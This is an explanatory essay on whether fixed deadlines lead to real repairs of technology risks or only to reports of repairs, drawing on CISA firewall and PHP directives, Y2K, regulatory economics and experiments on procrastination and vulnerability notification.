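# Do Fixed Deadlines Get Technology Risks Repaired?

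## What a fixed deadline is and how to tell a repair from a report

A fixed deadline is a calendar date by which someone must complete a required action. Governments and companies set such dates for many technical hazards, from software flaws to missing safety equipment on trains. The people under the deadline usually have to remove the hazard and report that they removed it. It is hard to tell whether fixed deadlines produce repairs or mainly reports of repairs, because most of the evidence comes from such reports.

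A recent American case shows the difference between a repair and a report. On 25 September 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US federal civilian agencies, issued an emergency directive about two flaws in Cisco firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network. Hackers were already using the flaws to break in. *ED 25-03* gave agencies until the end of the next day to install Cisco's latest updates and until 2 October to submit an inventory. In November CISA reviewed the agencies' reports and found devices marked "patched" that had been updated to a version still open to attack, SecurityWeek reported.

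Two firewalls could have the same entry in the template even if the agency had installed a version without the flaws on one and the wrong version on the other. A hacker could still get into the second much as before. The agency may have made this mistake honestly. Some agencies could not find the latest software, according to SecurityWeek, and CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) mentions multiple organisations that believed they had updated.

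### Remediation, mitigation, documentation, verification

Remediation means removing a hazard from the system that has it, whether by correcting the faulty part, replacing it or withdrawing it from use. US agencies did all three when preparing their computers for the year 2000. A Clinton White House progress summary, from when 27% of the government's most important systems were ready, lists 4,700 still under repair, 915 awaiting replacement and 381 due for retirement.

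Mitigation makes a hazard less likely or less harmful while it remains in the system. For example, an administrator who cannot yet update a web server can put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks, but an attacker who gets round the filter can still use the flaw. Regulators sometimes accept mitigation. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, does not require a provider to fully remediate a flaw once mitigation means that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. This may well be a sensible use of scarce engineers, but a count that combines mitigations with repairs will overstate how many hazards are gone.

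Documentation covers the inventories, plans, certificates and reports that describe or assert remediation, whether or not it happened. It can be useful, as when CISA caught the wrong firewall versions by reading it, but outsiders can see paperwork far more easily than the state of a machine. Bahman Sistany, an independent researcher, makes this point about software companies in *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), arguing that a record of how a company manages its known flaws is the cheapest thing for it to invest in and the easiest to substitute for fixing them.

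Independent verification is a check of claimed repairs by someone who neither did nor ordered the work. CISA's review of the firewall returns falls somewhat short of this, since CISA had ordered the updates and was using the agencies' own data. An inspector general who tests the machines would qualify. Self-certification is the opposite of independent verification. Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) describes an inspector general's criticism of a US defence agency's claims about Y2K, the year-2000 computer fault. The agency's acting director replied that the department's first plan allowed systems to be "self-certified with the aid of a checklist", without testing.

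All of these definitions depend on naming the hazard correctly, which can be hard. In the firewall case, CISA (2026) announced in April 2026 that a malicious program called FIRESTARTER could survive both a software update and a restart. Hackers had planted it on one agency's firewall before the September directive and used it to get back in the following March without exploiting the original flaws, according to The Record's *CISA*, a news report on the breach. An agency that installed the right version had remediated the hazard if the hazard is the flaw, but it might have remediated nothing if the hazard is an intruder inside the network.

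### Four ways of timing a duty

A deadline puts less pressure on people who can expect a postponement, so it matters who has the power to move it.

Nobody can move a hazard-set date, because it comes from the hazard itself. The standard example is 1 January 2000. Garamone (1998) explains in *Y2K Problem Will Be Nuisance, Not Crisis* that the computer industry had for decades saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a machine might read "00" as 1900. 1 January 2000 was therefore the trigger date, meaning the day on which a hazard or a legal duty takes effect. Officials could move only their own earlier targets. According to the White House summary, the target for putting the fixes into service moved from November 1999 to March 1999.

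A regulator-set date is one that a legislature, agency or standards body chooses and can change. FedRAMP had planned to make new rules on handling software flaws mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period to the start of 2028. In June 2026 it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 and cut the grace period to three months. Authorities can also push dates back. A grace period is itself a short postponement announced in advance.

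A rolling clock counts days from an event. On 26 October 2026, CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited (the KEV catalogue). MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that federal agencies had until 29 October to fix them. CISA controls this kind of clock by deciding when to list a flaw and how many days to allow, but agencies have some control too. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued in June 2026, allows 3 to 60 days, and that an agency can shift the timeline by taking a system off the internet. For the least urgent flaws, agencies need only act at the next scheduled major upgrade, which, as Sistany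 points out, leaves a class of known flaws in government systems with no set date for repair.

A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability at which specified safeguards or a halt become due, whatever the date. For example, a developer might promise not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided until stronger protections are in place. The people who wrote the threshold can change it, and whoever chooses the test has a good deal of influence over when anyone notices that a model has crossed it.

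Rules often mix these. In the firewall directive, CISA set calendar dates for the first round of updates and a rolling clock for the rest, which required agencies to install each later Cisco update within 48 hours of its release.

### Counting repairs

The most useful single number for judging a repair programme is remediation coverage:

$$\text{remediation coverage} = \frac{\text{hazards remediated}}{\text{hazards identified}}$$

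The share of flaws repaired depends on how one counts them. For software, Sistany proposes using confirmed flaws, with duplicates removed, as the denominator, because raw output from scanning tools is full of false alarms. The numerator includes only flaws that are no longer present in the product, so a flaw that engineers have merely mitigated counts as unrepaired. He concedes that other conventions are defensible, but two organisations' figures are comparable only if both state which convention they used.

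People often judge repair programmes by speed instead, and speed can mislead badly. Here is an invented organisation over two years:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws identified | 100 | 200 |
| Flaws fixed | 40 | 52 |
| Flaws left unfixed | 60 | 148 |
| Median time to fix | 9 days | 9 days |
| Remediation coverage | 40% | 26% |

The median repair time stayed at nine days and the number of repairs rose by 30%, but the stock of known, unfixed flaws more than doubled. A manager who looks only at the median or the number of repairs will miss that growth. The median covers only the flaws that the staff fixed, so it leaves out the 148 they didn't get to. One can measure speed and coverage together by calculating the share of all identified flaws that the staff fixed within nine days. About half of the repairs met that mark, so the share fell from roughly 20 out of 100 (20%) in year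 one to 26 out of 200 (13%) in year two.

Something close to this has happened. Sistany cites Verizon's figures, in which organisations fully fixed 38% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Sistany also cites a finding by the security company Qualys that the median time to close a flaw stayed at nine days.

Coverage has its own weakness, because an organisation can raise it by looking for fewer hazards. Suppose the staff in the example want to get back to 40% in year two. They could fix 28 more flaws, which would make 80 out of 200. Or they could narrow the search so that 70 of the unfixed flaws never reach the list, which would make 52 out of 130 without any further repairs. Sistany lists some ordinary ways to narrow the search: scan fewer systems, retire a scanning tool, or require more certainty before recording a flaw.

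The total can also shrink for good reasons, which makes the practice hard to police. Route Fifty's *DOD is behind schedule in key date code size-up* (1998) reports that the US Defense Department cut its list of "mission-critical" systems from 3,695 to 3,143 during its Y2K work, which its deputy secretary attributed to better criteria. He may have been right, but if 1,000 systems on the list had been ready both before and after the cut (again an invented figure), coverage would have risen from 27% to 32% without any repairs. The department later required its branches to report and explain every change in a system's mission-critical status. Sistany wants much the same for software, with the ratio published alongside the scope of the search behind it. People could still search less, but an auditor would have something to examine.

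Coverage can also fall without any slackening of effort, because organisations that search harder find more flaws. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the number of reported software flaws was up 114% on the whole of 2025, and attributes the growth to AI tools that find flaws. The number of patches in the catalogue of one vendor, Ivanti, rose by only 22%. The two counts cover different sets of products, so dividing one by the other would not give a coverage rate, but under those conditions engineers could work considerably harder and still see their coverage drop.

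Another problem is that coverage counts every hazard equally. Staff tend to fix the easy flaws first, and Sistany argues that the hard ones left over, such as flaws in a system's basic design, are often the ones attackers value most. He admits the correlation is loose, since some very dangerous flaws are easy to fix. Where it holds, 40% coverage means that less than 40% of the danger has been removed.

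### What a quiet deadline day can show

If the deadline passes and nothing goes wrong, the repairs may have worked, or the hazard may have been too minor to cause trouble even if everyone had ignored it. The counterfactual problem is that an observer can see what happened after the repairs but not what would have happened without them.

In the PHP case, for example, informed people were looking at different parts of the evidence in the same week. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said his company had seen attempted attacks climb from thousands before the public announcement to millions. The security company CrowdStrike, in an analysis that MeriTalk describes, had seen no successful attacks by 23 October. It thought a universal attack unlikely, because an attacker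 has to adapt the published code to each target's version of PHP and its surrounding software. If the following months were quiet, that alone would not show whether the rush to patch or the difficulty of the attack was responsible.

A quiet day is weak evidence of whether a hazard was serious and properly repaired or was trivial. Suppose a serious hazard, properly repaired, leads to a quiet day 90% of the time, and a trivial one does so 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after a quiet day, put the odds at 18 to 19 that the hazard was serious, which is barely different from even. Learning more requires cases where people left the hazard in place, and some assurance that they did not simply have less to fear from it.

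Whether the owner would have made the repair without a deadline is a separate question from whether the hazard would have caused harm, though people easily confuse the two. Even if the hazard was serious and the repair was real, the owner might have made it anyway, because equipment wears out, suppliers issue updates, and companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters. We should credit a deadline only with the repairs it caused or brought forward.

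A claim that a deadline worked therefore has to face three tests:

1. Was the hazard removed?
2. Did someone independent check?
3. Would it have been removed anyway?

Inspecting the system can show whether the flaw was removed, and whether the removal was checked depends on who did the inspecting. Neither helps much in telling whether the deadline caused the removal. That requires a comparison with similar owners who had no deadline, or with the same owners before they had one. In the firewall directive, CISA told agencies to permanently disconnect certain older devices by 30 September 2025, and Cisco was ending support for those models by the same date. An agency that had already scheduled their removal for that week would have got rid of the flaws on time, and an inspector could have confirmed it, but the directive would not have caused the removal.

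## Why a deadline might speed repair, and why it might produce paperwork

A deadline can cause a repair only if the owner would otherwise have put it off. Economists have two main explanations for why people put off worthwhile repairs. They may lack self-control, or they may be betting that the regulator will back down. In theory, a firm date helps with both. But it also gives the owner a reason to file a report instead of making the repair, or to make the repair badly. The examples below use invented costs, and the repair always costs 10.

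### Putting it off until tomorrow

Almost everyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, most people put the work off. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin use this example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) to introduce present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In their model, a person counts today's costs in full and multiplies all later costs by the same fraction, however far off they are.

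Suppose the owner of a web server with a known flaw multiplies future costs by 0.8. The repair costs 10, and each day of delay adds 1, which she pays later. On any given morning her choices look like this:

| Day of repair | Total cost | Cost as she weighs it this morning |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 |
| Tomorrow | 11 | 8.8 |
| In two days | 12 | 9.6 |
| In three days | 13 | 10.4 |

Repairing it tomorrow looks cheapest, so she waits. The next morning she faces the same table, because yesterday's delay can't be undone. If she believes every morning that she will do the job tomorrow, she never does it, even though she never decides against it. After 30 days she has run up 30 in delay costs to put off a job that costs 10.

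O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive because she doesn't foresee that she will feel the same way tomorrow. They call a person sophisticated if she has the same bias but predicts it correctly. With these costs, a sophisticated person would accept a delay of two days but not three, so she makes the repair as soon as she sees that waiting would mean three days or more.

People who know that they have the bias may still put off a repair forever if they underestimate it, a case that O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) also consider in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*. If the server's owner thinks that her future self will multiply by 0.84 instead of 0.8, she expects that self to tolerate at most one day's delay. Each day, she therefore expects to make the repair within two days if she puts it off, finds that wait acceptable, and so never makes the repair.

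On the day of a deadline, the owner can no longer put the repair off until tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who reaches the last day has to act. A real deadline needs a penalty, but it can be small for this kind of owner, because she already wants to make the repair and the penalty only has to outweigh the appeal of waiting one more day. If she misses the date, pays a late fee and makes the repair the next day, she multiplies the total, 11 plus the fee, by 0.8. The result exceeds the 10 for repairing on time once the fee is more than 1.5.

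But she acts on the last day, which may be the worst one. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who has four weeks to write a report and must skip one Saturday film to do it. The films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and a present-biased person gives missing a future film half the weight of missing one now. A person without present bias writes the report in the first week and misses a mediocre film. A sophisticated person with the bias writes it in the second week. A naive one puts it off until the fourth week and misses the best film.

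This seems to be a reason for early deadlines, but the best day for a repair may depend on things only the owner knows, such as when a hospital can take a system offline. In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show that when the cost of a task varies and only the person doing it knows the cost, a manager can design incentives that get ideal timing from people without present bias, but often can't get it from procrastinators.

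If procrastination explains the delay, repairs should cluster just before the date, and they should be real, because the owners wanted to make them. The clustering proves little by itself, since an owner whose customers suffer the harm from delay has reason to wait until the last day even without any weakness of will. Better evidence would come from owners who suffer the harm themselves, or from small late fees that have large effects. The model also fits some laboratory evidence poorly. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (Cerrone and Lades, 2017), sophisticated participants did a task later than naive ones. The model also describes a single person, whereas people in an organisation have colleagues to nag them. Still, a manager who would have to pay for a repair out of this year's budget, and who expects to have moved on before any disaster, may behave much as if she had present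 bias.

Present bias can also produce paperwork instead of repairs, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The 2002 paper is mainly about projects with two stages that bring no benefit until both are complete. In the server example, the owner feels she saves 0.2 for each unit of cost she puts off by a day, and she counts a day's delay as a loss of 0.8, so she will do a stage today only if it costs less than 4. If the job is split into an inventory that costs 2 and repairs that cost 8, she finishes the inventory, plans to start the repairs tomorrow, and never does. She would complete the whole job if it were split into three stages costing about 3.3 each.

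O'Donoghue and Rabin add that procrastinators who divide up the work themselves tend to choose a split that hurts them, because the same bias tempts them to leave the hard part for later. Someone with 12 hours of work and a limit of 8 hours a day will tend to plan 4 hours for the first day and 8 for the second. A regulator who sets a deadline for the inventory but not for the repairs should probably expect complete inventories and few repairs.

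### Betting on a postponement

Suppose instead that the owner is a firm with no trouble planning ahead. It can pay 10 for the repair or a penalty of 30 for missing the date. If the probability of postponement is $p$, waiting costs the firm $30(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 10 when $p$ is above two-thirds. A firm that thinks postponement is 70% likely will wait, even though the penalty is three times the cost of the repair.

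This assumes that a postponement frees the firm from the repair altogether. If it only delays the repair by a year and saves the firm a tenth of the cost, waiting costs $30(1-p) + 9p$, and the firm has to be more than 95% sure of a postponement before waiting is cheaper. A regulator who grants one short extension should therefore lose far fewer repairs than one who postpones indefinitely, though after three short extensions in a row firms may treat them as an indefinite postponement.

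The chance of postponement depends on what other firms do. A regulator can fine firms if only 5% are unprepared, but if 80% are, enforcing the rule might shut down much of an industry. Suppose, for simplicity, that the probability of postponement equals the share of firms that are late. A firm that expects more than two-thirds of the others to be late will then wait. If all firms expect this, they all wait and the regulator postpones. If they all expect fewer than two-thirds to be late, they all make the repair and the date holds, even though the costs and the penalty are the same.

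Economists worked out much of this by studying technology-forcing rules, which set standards that firms cannot meet with their current products. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed US car-emission rules as a game between firms and a regulator who doesn't know the firms' costs. Firms have a reason to hold back, because quick progress reveals that they can do more and may lead to a tougher standard next time. Similarly, a company that fixes flaws in three days when the rule allows fourteen could face a shorter deadline later.

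Yao assumed that the government would enforce its standard. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, dropped that assumption. In Kleit's model, everyone knows the firm's costs, but the firm does not know whether the standard will hold. The agency always wants to enforce it, but the president may have enough control over the agency to grant relief. The firm first decides how much to invest in early engineering, which is generally the cheaper way to comply. It then learns whether the standard stands and, if it does, must make up any shortfall at the last minute. If the firm has invested little, enforcement is expensive for society as well as for the firm, so a president who cares about the public may prefer to relax the standard.

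But once a president grants relief, the firm expects it again and makes no early investment in the next round. A president will therefore turn down a firm that has narrowly missed the standard, because the saving is too small to justify losing that investment. Kleit concludes that a firm that isn't going to comply will miss by a wide margin, so that any president who can grant relief will do so.

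Kleit's numerical examples suggest that such standards are fragile. When early and last-minute compliance were equally costly, the firm complied only if it thought the chance of a president with the power to grant relief was below 54.5%. Making last-minute compliance six times as costly lowered that limit to 42.6%. The higher cost gives the firm more reason to fear enforcement, but it also makes the government more reluctant to enforce. The limit fell from 54.5% to 20% when the government cared very little about the next round, perhaps because of an election. Having many firms in the industry made enforcement easier only if their costs differed.

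Car makers' behaviour only partly fits the theory. In 1984 and 1985 they petitioned for relief from fuel-economy standards under a 1975 law, and the government granted it just as the affected model years began. But Kleit acknowledges that under the pollution rules of the 1970s they complained loudly, won some delay and eventually fitted the control devices. Despite the delay, those rules led to a great deal of repair, since a car from the early 1980s emitted less than a tenth as much pollution as an uncontrolled model from 1967.

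Firms betting on postponement would do less work towards a date that an authority can move than towards one that nobody can, such as 1 January 2000, and the laggards among them would be a long way behind. Procrastinators would put off the work whether or not the date could move, and then do it at the end.

### Reporting in place of repairing

A firm that expects the date to hold can also file a report saying that it made the repair when it didn't. Suppose the report costs 2 and satisfies the inspector with probability $q$. If the inspector sees through it, the firm pays the penalty of 30. The report is cheaper than the repair when

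$$2 + 30(1-q) < 10,$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 0.73. With an inspector who accepts 90% of false reports, a report costs the firm 5 on average, a repair costs 10, and doing nothing costs 30. A regulator who convinces this firm that there will be no postponement gets a report out of it and no repair. So a credible deadline can make paperwork more common if nobody checks the work.

If an inspector accepts every report but also tests the machines at a random sample of firms, repair becomes the cheaper choice once the sample covers more than about 27% of firms. A penalty of 80 would lower that threshold to 10%, although the regulator might be reluctant to impose such a large one. If leaving the hazard in place would cost the firm itself more than 8 on average, it should make the repair even if no inspector would ever catch it.

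This calculation is about fraud, but a gap between reports and repairs can also appear when everyone is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider workers whose employer can measure some of their tasks better than others. If time spent on one task leaves less for the rest, strong rewards for a measured task draw effort away from unmeasured ones. This helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. In a security team, a manager can easily see whether a report arrived on time, but judging whether a repair is sound is much harder. Punishing late reports more harshly may therefore make reports more punctual while leaving people less time for repairs.

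The argument depends on whether the tasks compete. Staff can't repair a machine they don't know they have, so pressure to complete an inventory may well lead to more repairs, though pressure to write a fourth status report in the same month probably won't.

Sociologists offer an explanation that relies less on deliberate calculation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies because society expects them to. These policies bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help anyone do the work. Because following them closely might interfere with the work, managers let practice differ from policy and avoid examining the difference closely. Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does "decoupling".

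Vague laws seem to encourage decoupling. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, argued that when a law leaves compliance undefined, employers create offices and procedures that look like compliance, and judges may come to accept them as compliance. If she is right, an order to "have a risk-management plan by June" should produce more decoupling than an order to install a particular software update by June.

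A gap between what a company reports and what it does can arise without anyone intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Among companies under identical pressures, the gap took different forms and had different causes. Where local staff responded without coordination from the centre, it was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. An inspector who finds a false report therefore can't infer much about motive, and heavier penalties may do little to close a gap that managers don't know about.

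Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think the usual view of decoupling is too narrow. Organisations now face growing pressure to do what their policies say, but staff may carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. For example, an inspector who checked only software versions would have passed an updated firewall that still had the FIRESTARTER program on it.

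If paper compliance is common, owners should report nearly all repairs complete by the deadline, while independent inspectors find considerably fewer. The gap should be wider where routine inspections cover only documents, and where someone other than the owner would suffer the harm.

### Hurrying

Some owners make a real repair by the deadline but do it badly. A team that is running late tends to cut work the inspector can't see, and testing is an obvious candidate because it comes last. Suppose 40% of untested repairs are faulty and each day of testing halves that share. A team repairing 100 machines would leave about 5 faulty repairs if it had three days left for testing and 40 if it had none, but in either case it could truthfully report 100 repairs on time.

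Late starters also have fewer ways to comply. Kleit notes that car makers who began early could design more efficient cars, while those who ran out of time could only restrict the mix of cars they sold. Other late starters may fit stop-gap technology that they then have to replace.

Fear of running late can lead to hasty work. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper over a weekend full of televised sport. She can write it on Friday night, or write a better one by taking all of Saturday or Sunday. Saturday would be the best choice, but a sophisticated person foresees that she would then put it off until Sunday and miss the football, which she likes most, so she writes a worse paper on Friday. A manager who doesn't trust the staff to finish a thorough repair might order a crude one for the same reason.

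Interim deadlines could prevent a last-minute rush, but would leave less time for each part. *Performance of Procrastinators* (2008) presents an economic model of a person with two tasks. An interim deadline halves the time available for the first task, when the person could otherwise work on both until the end.

A hurried repair may still be the right choice. If attackers are already using a flaw, a fix with a 60% chance of working today could be better than one with a 95% chance in three days. Haste should lead to more failed repairs, outages and repeat visits among jobs that staff finished just before the date. But difficult jobs also tend to finish late, so a fair comparison needs repairs of similar difficulty.

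### When the regulator has a deadline too

Legislatures often set deadlines for the regulators themselves, and firms may be unable to start work until an agency has written the detailed rules. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, argue that setting the timing of an agency's work is one of the more basic ways to control it, and that scholars had largely overlooked this while studying appointments, procedures and budget reviews.

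A statutory deadline gives outsiders something to enforce. American courts tend to defer to a slow agency because it may have good reasons to work on other things first. Challenges to unreasonable delay are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline for a particular action, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. According to court opinions quoted by Wu (2025) in the *New York University Law Review*, such delay matters because companies have to plan around a decision the agency hasn't made, and they or their competitors can lose opportunities while they wait.

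Agencies still miss statutory deadlines. A single 1984 waste law set at least 44 deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency, and Mastrodimos (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, point out that agencies never issue some of the required rules. A firm that has seen an agency miss its own deadline has some reason to doubt the deadline the agency sets for the firm.

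Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also applies to agencies. If only one of two rules has a deadline, staff have a reason to neglect the other, even if it deals with a worse hazard. They may also save time by consulting fewer people, so Gersen and O'Connell examined the use of alternative procedures and the extent of public participation as well as how long agencies took.

### What to look for

More than one of these mechanisms can operate in the same programme. For example, a firm might put off repairs for two years in the hope that the deadline will be postponed, then hurry when it isn't.

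| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastination | Real repairs cluster just before the date, even when owners bear the cost of delay; small late fees have large effects | Owners who bear the cost of delay finish no sooner under an earlier date |
| Betting on postponement | Owners do less when an authority can move the date; laggards are far behind | Owners prepare equally well for movable and immovable dates |
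| Paper compliance | Reports are nearly complete, but inspectors who test the machines find fewer repairs | Independent tests match the reports |
| Haste | Repairs finished just before the date fail more often than similar ones finished earlier | Early and late repairs of similar difficulty are equally sound |

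## Experiments on deadlines and on warnings without deadlines

Researchers can test whether deadlines cause people to finish work by choosing at random who gets one. The people with and without a deadline should then be much alike in other respects, so a large difference in what they finish probably comes from the deadline. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments with small tasks, often using students. Computer scientists have run related experiments in which they warned the owners of insecure systems but gave them no deadline.

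### Imposed, self-chosen and final dates

In the best-known deadline experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) recruited 60 students through advertisements at MIT to proofread three texts over three weeks. A computer program generated the texts, which were grammatical but meaningless, and the researchers planted 100 errors in each. They paid 10 cents for every error a student found and deducted $1 for each day a text was late. Some students had to submit one text every seven days, some chose their own three dates, and the rest could hand in everything on the last day.

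Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those with only a final deadline did worst on both measures, and those who chose their own deadlines came in between. Students with evenly spaced deadlines also reported spending more time on the work (84 minutes, against 51 for those with only a final deadline) and liked it least. Poor spacing seems to explain much of why students who chose their own deadlines did worse than those given evenly spaced ones. Among the ten who spaced their own deadlines roughly evenly, the gap in errors found was 79% smaller, though ten is a small group.

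Ariely and Wertenbroch also compared two sections of a course in which students wrote three papers. Grades averaged 88.8 in the section with imposed dates and 85.7 in the section that chose its own. But *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) reanalysed the raw data and found no significant gain from imposed dates on the three papers themselves.

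The proofreading result then failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 participants after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. Deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. An almost identical experiment with 120 participants a year earlier had given virtually the same results. *Psychological Science*, which published the original study, published the replication in July 2026.

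Hyndman and Bisin could not copy the original experiment exactly, because Ariely no longer had the instructions. They moved the task online and doubled the pay and the penalties. Only about 50 of their 124 participants submitted all three texts, whereas Ariely and Wertenbroch mention no dropouts. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, assuming that scores would vary as much as they had in the original data. Scores varied much more, probably because so many people handed in nothing, so the replication could have missed a moderate benefit.

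Hyndman and Bisin note that the average earnings reported in the original study don't match its pay rule, under which many participants should have lost money. Ariely told them that, as far as he recalled, the problem never came up. The two later runs together had about four times as many participants and produced the same result, so they probably deserve more weight.

People still want deadlines. In the replication, 93% of the participants who could choose their own dates set early deadlines for both of the first two texts. That managers and officials like deadlines is therefore poor evidence that deadlines work.

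### Finishing a job at all

A software flaw is usually either fixed or not, while a proofreader can hand in half-finished work for part of the pay. Bisin and Hyndman's 2020 experiment used a task closer to fixing a flaw. They gave 197 students two weeks to alphabetize up to three lists of 150 or 200 words, at $15 a list. If a list contained any mistake, the student had to find it without being told where it was. A student who missed the deadline for a list could no longer complete it.

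Students with only a final date completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with evenly spaced imposed dates and 36.8% for those who could set their own dates. Only the difference between 47.0% and 36.8% was statistically significant, so imposed dates may have done no harm, but they clearly didn't produce a large gain.

The effect of imposed dates on timing is more likely to carry over to repair programmes than their effect on totals. When students had imposed dates, completions jumped just before each one. By the dates for the first two lists, these students had finished at least as many as students without imposed dates. But the students without them kept finishing lists until the end of the fortnight, and overtook the others. The dates brought work forward and also shut out students who would have finished late. A repair deadline doesn't usually shut anyone out, since an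 administrator can install an update the day after it was due, so it would be wrong to read the lower totals as a forecast for repair programmes.

Many students began close to the deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time to correct it. Students who gave up on one list were very likely to abandon the rest. An engineer who first tests an update on the night before it is due similarly risks finding a fault too late to fix it.

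Bisin and Hyndman also used a questionnaire to estimate which students had present bias. Those students finished later than the others when they had a single list to do in one week, but not when they had three lists. If repeated tasks help people control themselves, a deadline may help less with monthly patching than with a one-off job such as replacing an old firewall.

Interim deadlines lowered the completion rate in an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), which Hyndman and Bisin describe. Participants could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when only the total counted, compared with about 40% when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. The weekly targets made it harder to catch up after a bad week, which may explain the difference.

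### Short deadlines, long deadlines and none

A regulator who sets a deadline also has to choose how long it should be. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues sent letters to 3,276 people on New Zealand's electoral roll, offering to give $10 to charity if the recipient filled in a five-minute online survey. A third of the recipients had about a week to respond, a third had a month and a third had no deadline.

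They compare their results with two earlier experiments. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Taubinsky (2014) invited people to take a survey that they could not complete until at least the next day, and sent reminders to some of them. The table shows the share of people who completed each task, excluding those who got reminders.

| Experiment | Short deadline | Long deadline | No deadline |
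|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 60% (5 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |
| Taubinsky | 59% (2 days) | 42% (21 days) | not tested |
| Knowles and colleagues | 6.6% (1 week) | 5.5% (1 month) | 8.3% |

Short deadlines beat long ones in all three experiments, but the New Zealand evidence is weak. The short deadline drew 70 replies there and the one-month deadline drew 59, a difference that chance alone would produce about 30% of the time by a simple test. Knowles and colleagues report a significant difference, using a regression that allows for similarities within each mailing, but they sent only three mailings, too few for that method to be reliable. Setting no deadline drew 89 replies, and its advantage over the one-month deadline is much harder to attribute to chance.

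People without a deadline replied quickly. Of their 89 replies, 41 came within three days and only three came after a month. People given a one-month deadline sent 21 replies in the first three days. Knowles and colleagues think people take a distant date as permission to put the job off, and some then forget it. They are less sure why setting no deadline brought so many replies in New Zealand and so few in Tversky and Shafir's experiment. The reward went to charity in New Zealand and to the participant in Tversky and Shafir's experiment, and the New Zealand survey's paper letter may have acted as a reminder as it lay around the house.

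In Taubinsky's experiment, reminders raised completion by 31 percentage points under the long deadline, to about 73%, and by 15 points under the short one, to about 74%. These increases suggest that forgetting matters a great deal. Once people had a reminder, the shorter deadline added almost nothing. A company whose staff forget repairs might get most of the benefit of a tight deadline from a decent reminder system.

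### Warning owners without giving them a date

A repair deadline usually comes with a warning about a hazard the owner may not have known existed. Before attributing repairs to the deadline, we need to know what effect the warning alone would have had.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tested warnings on more than 44,000 websites that attackers could exploit. They split the sites into five equal groups and sent no warnings about one group. For each of the other four, they sent warnings through a different channel: general addresses such as "webmaster", the registered owner of the web address, the hosting company, or outside security bodies such as national emergency response teams. Every two weeks they sent a reminder about sites that were still vulnerable. They tested whether each site was still vulnerable, so the results don't depend on what owners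 reported.

After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable. The warnings led to a statistically significant increase in repairs compared with the control group, but Stock and colleagues describe it as marginal.

Most warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. Recipients received only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. That comes to roughly 800 sites, or 2% of those the researchers tried to warn. During the month, about a quarter of the sites stopped being exploitable. Some owners may have acted on the email without opening the full report, but most of the improvement probably had other causes, such as routine software updates. If the researchers had not used a control group, they might have credited their emails with all of the improvement.

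The 40% figure also doesn't show what would happen if every owner read the warning. An administrator who opens a stranger's email about security is probably more careful than one who deletes it, and may have been more likely to update the site anyway.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of parties about other problems on their networks, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. They varied who received the message, how much detail it contained and which language it was in. Fully detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contact worked best, producing significantly more repairs than in the control group. Most of the people they contacted still did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem. Repeat messages didn't lead to more repairs.

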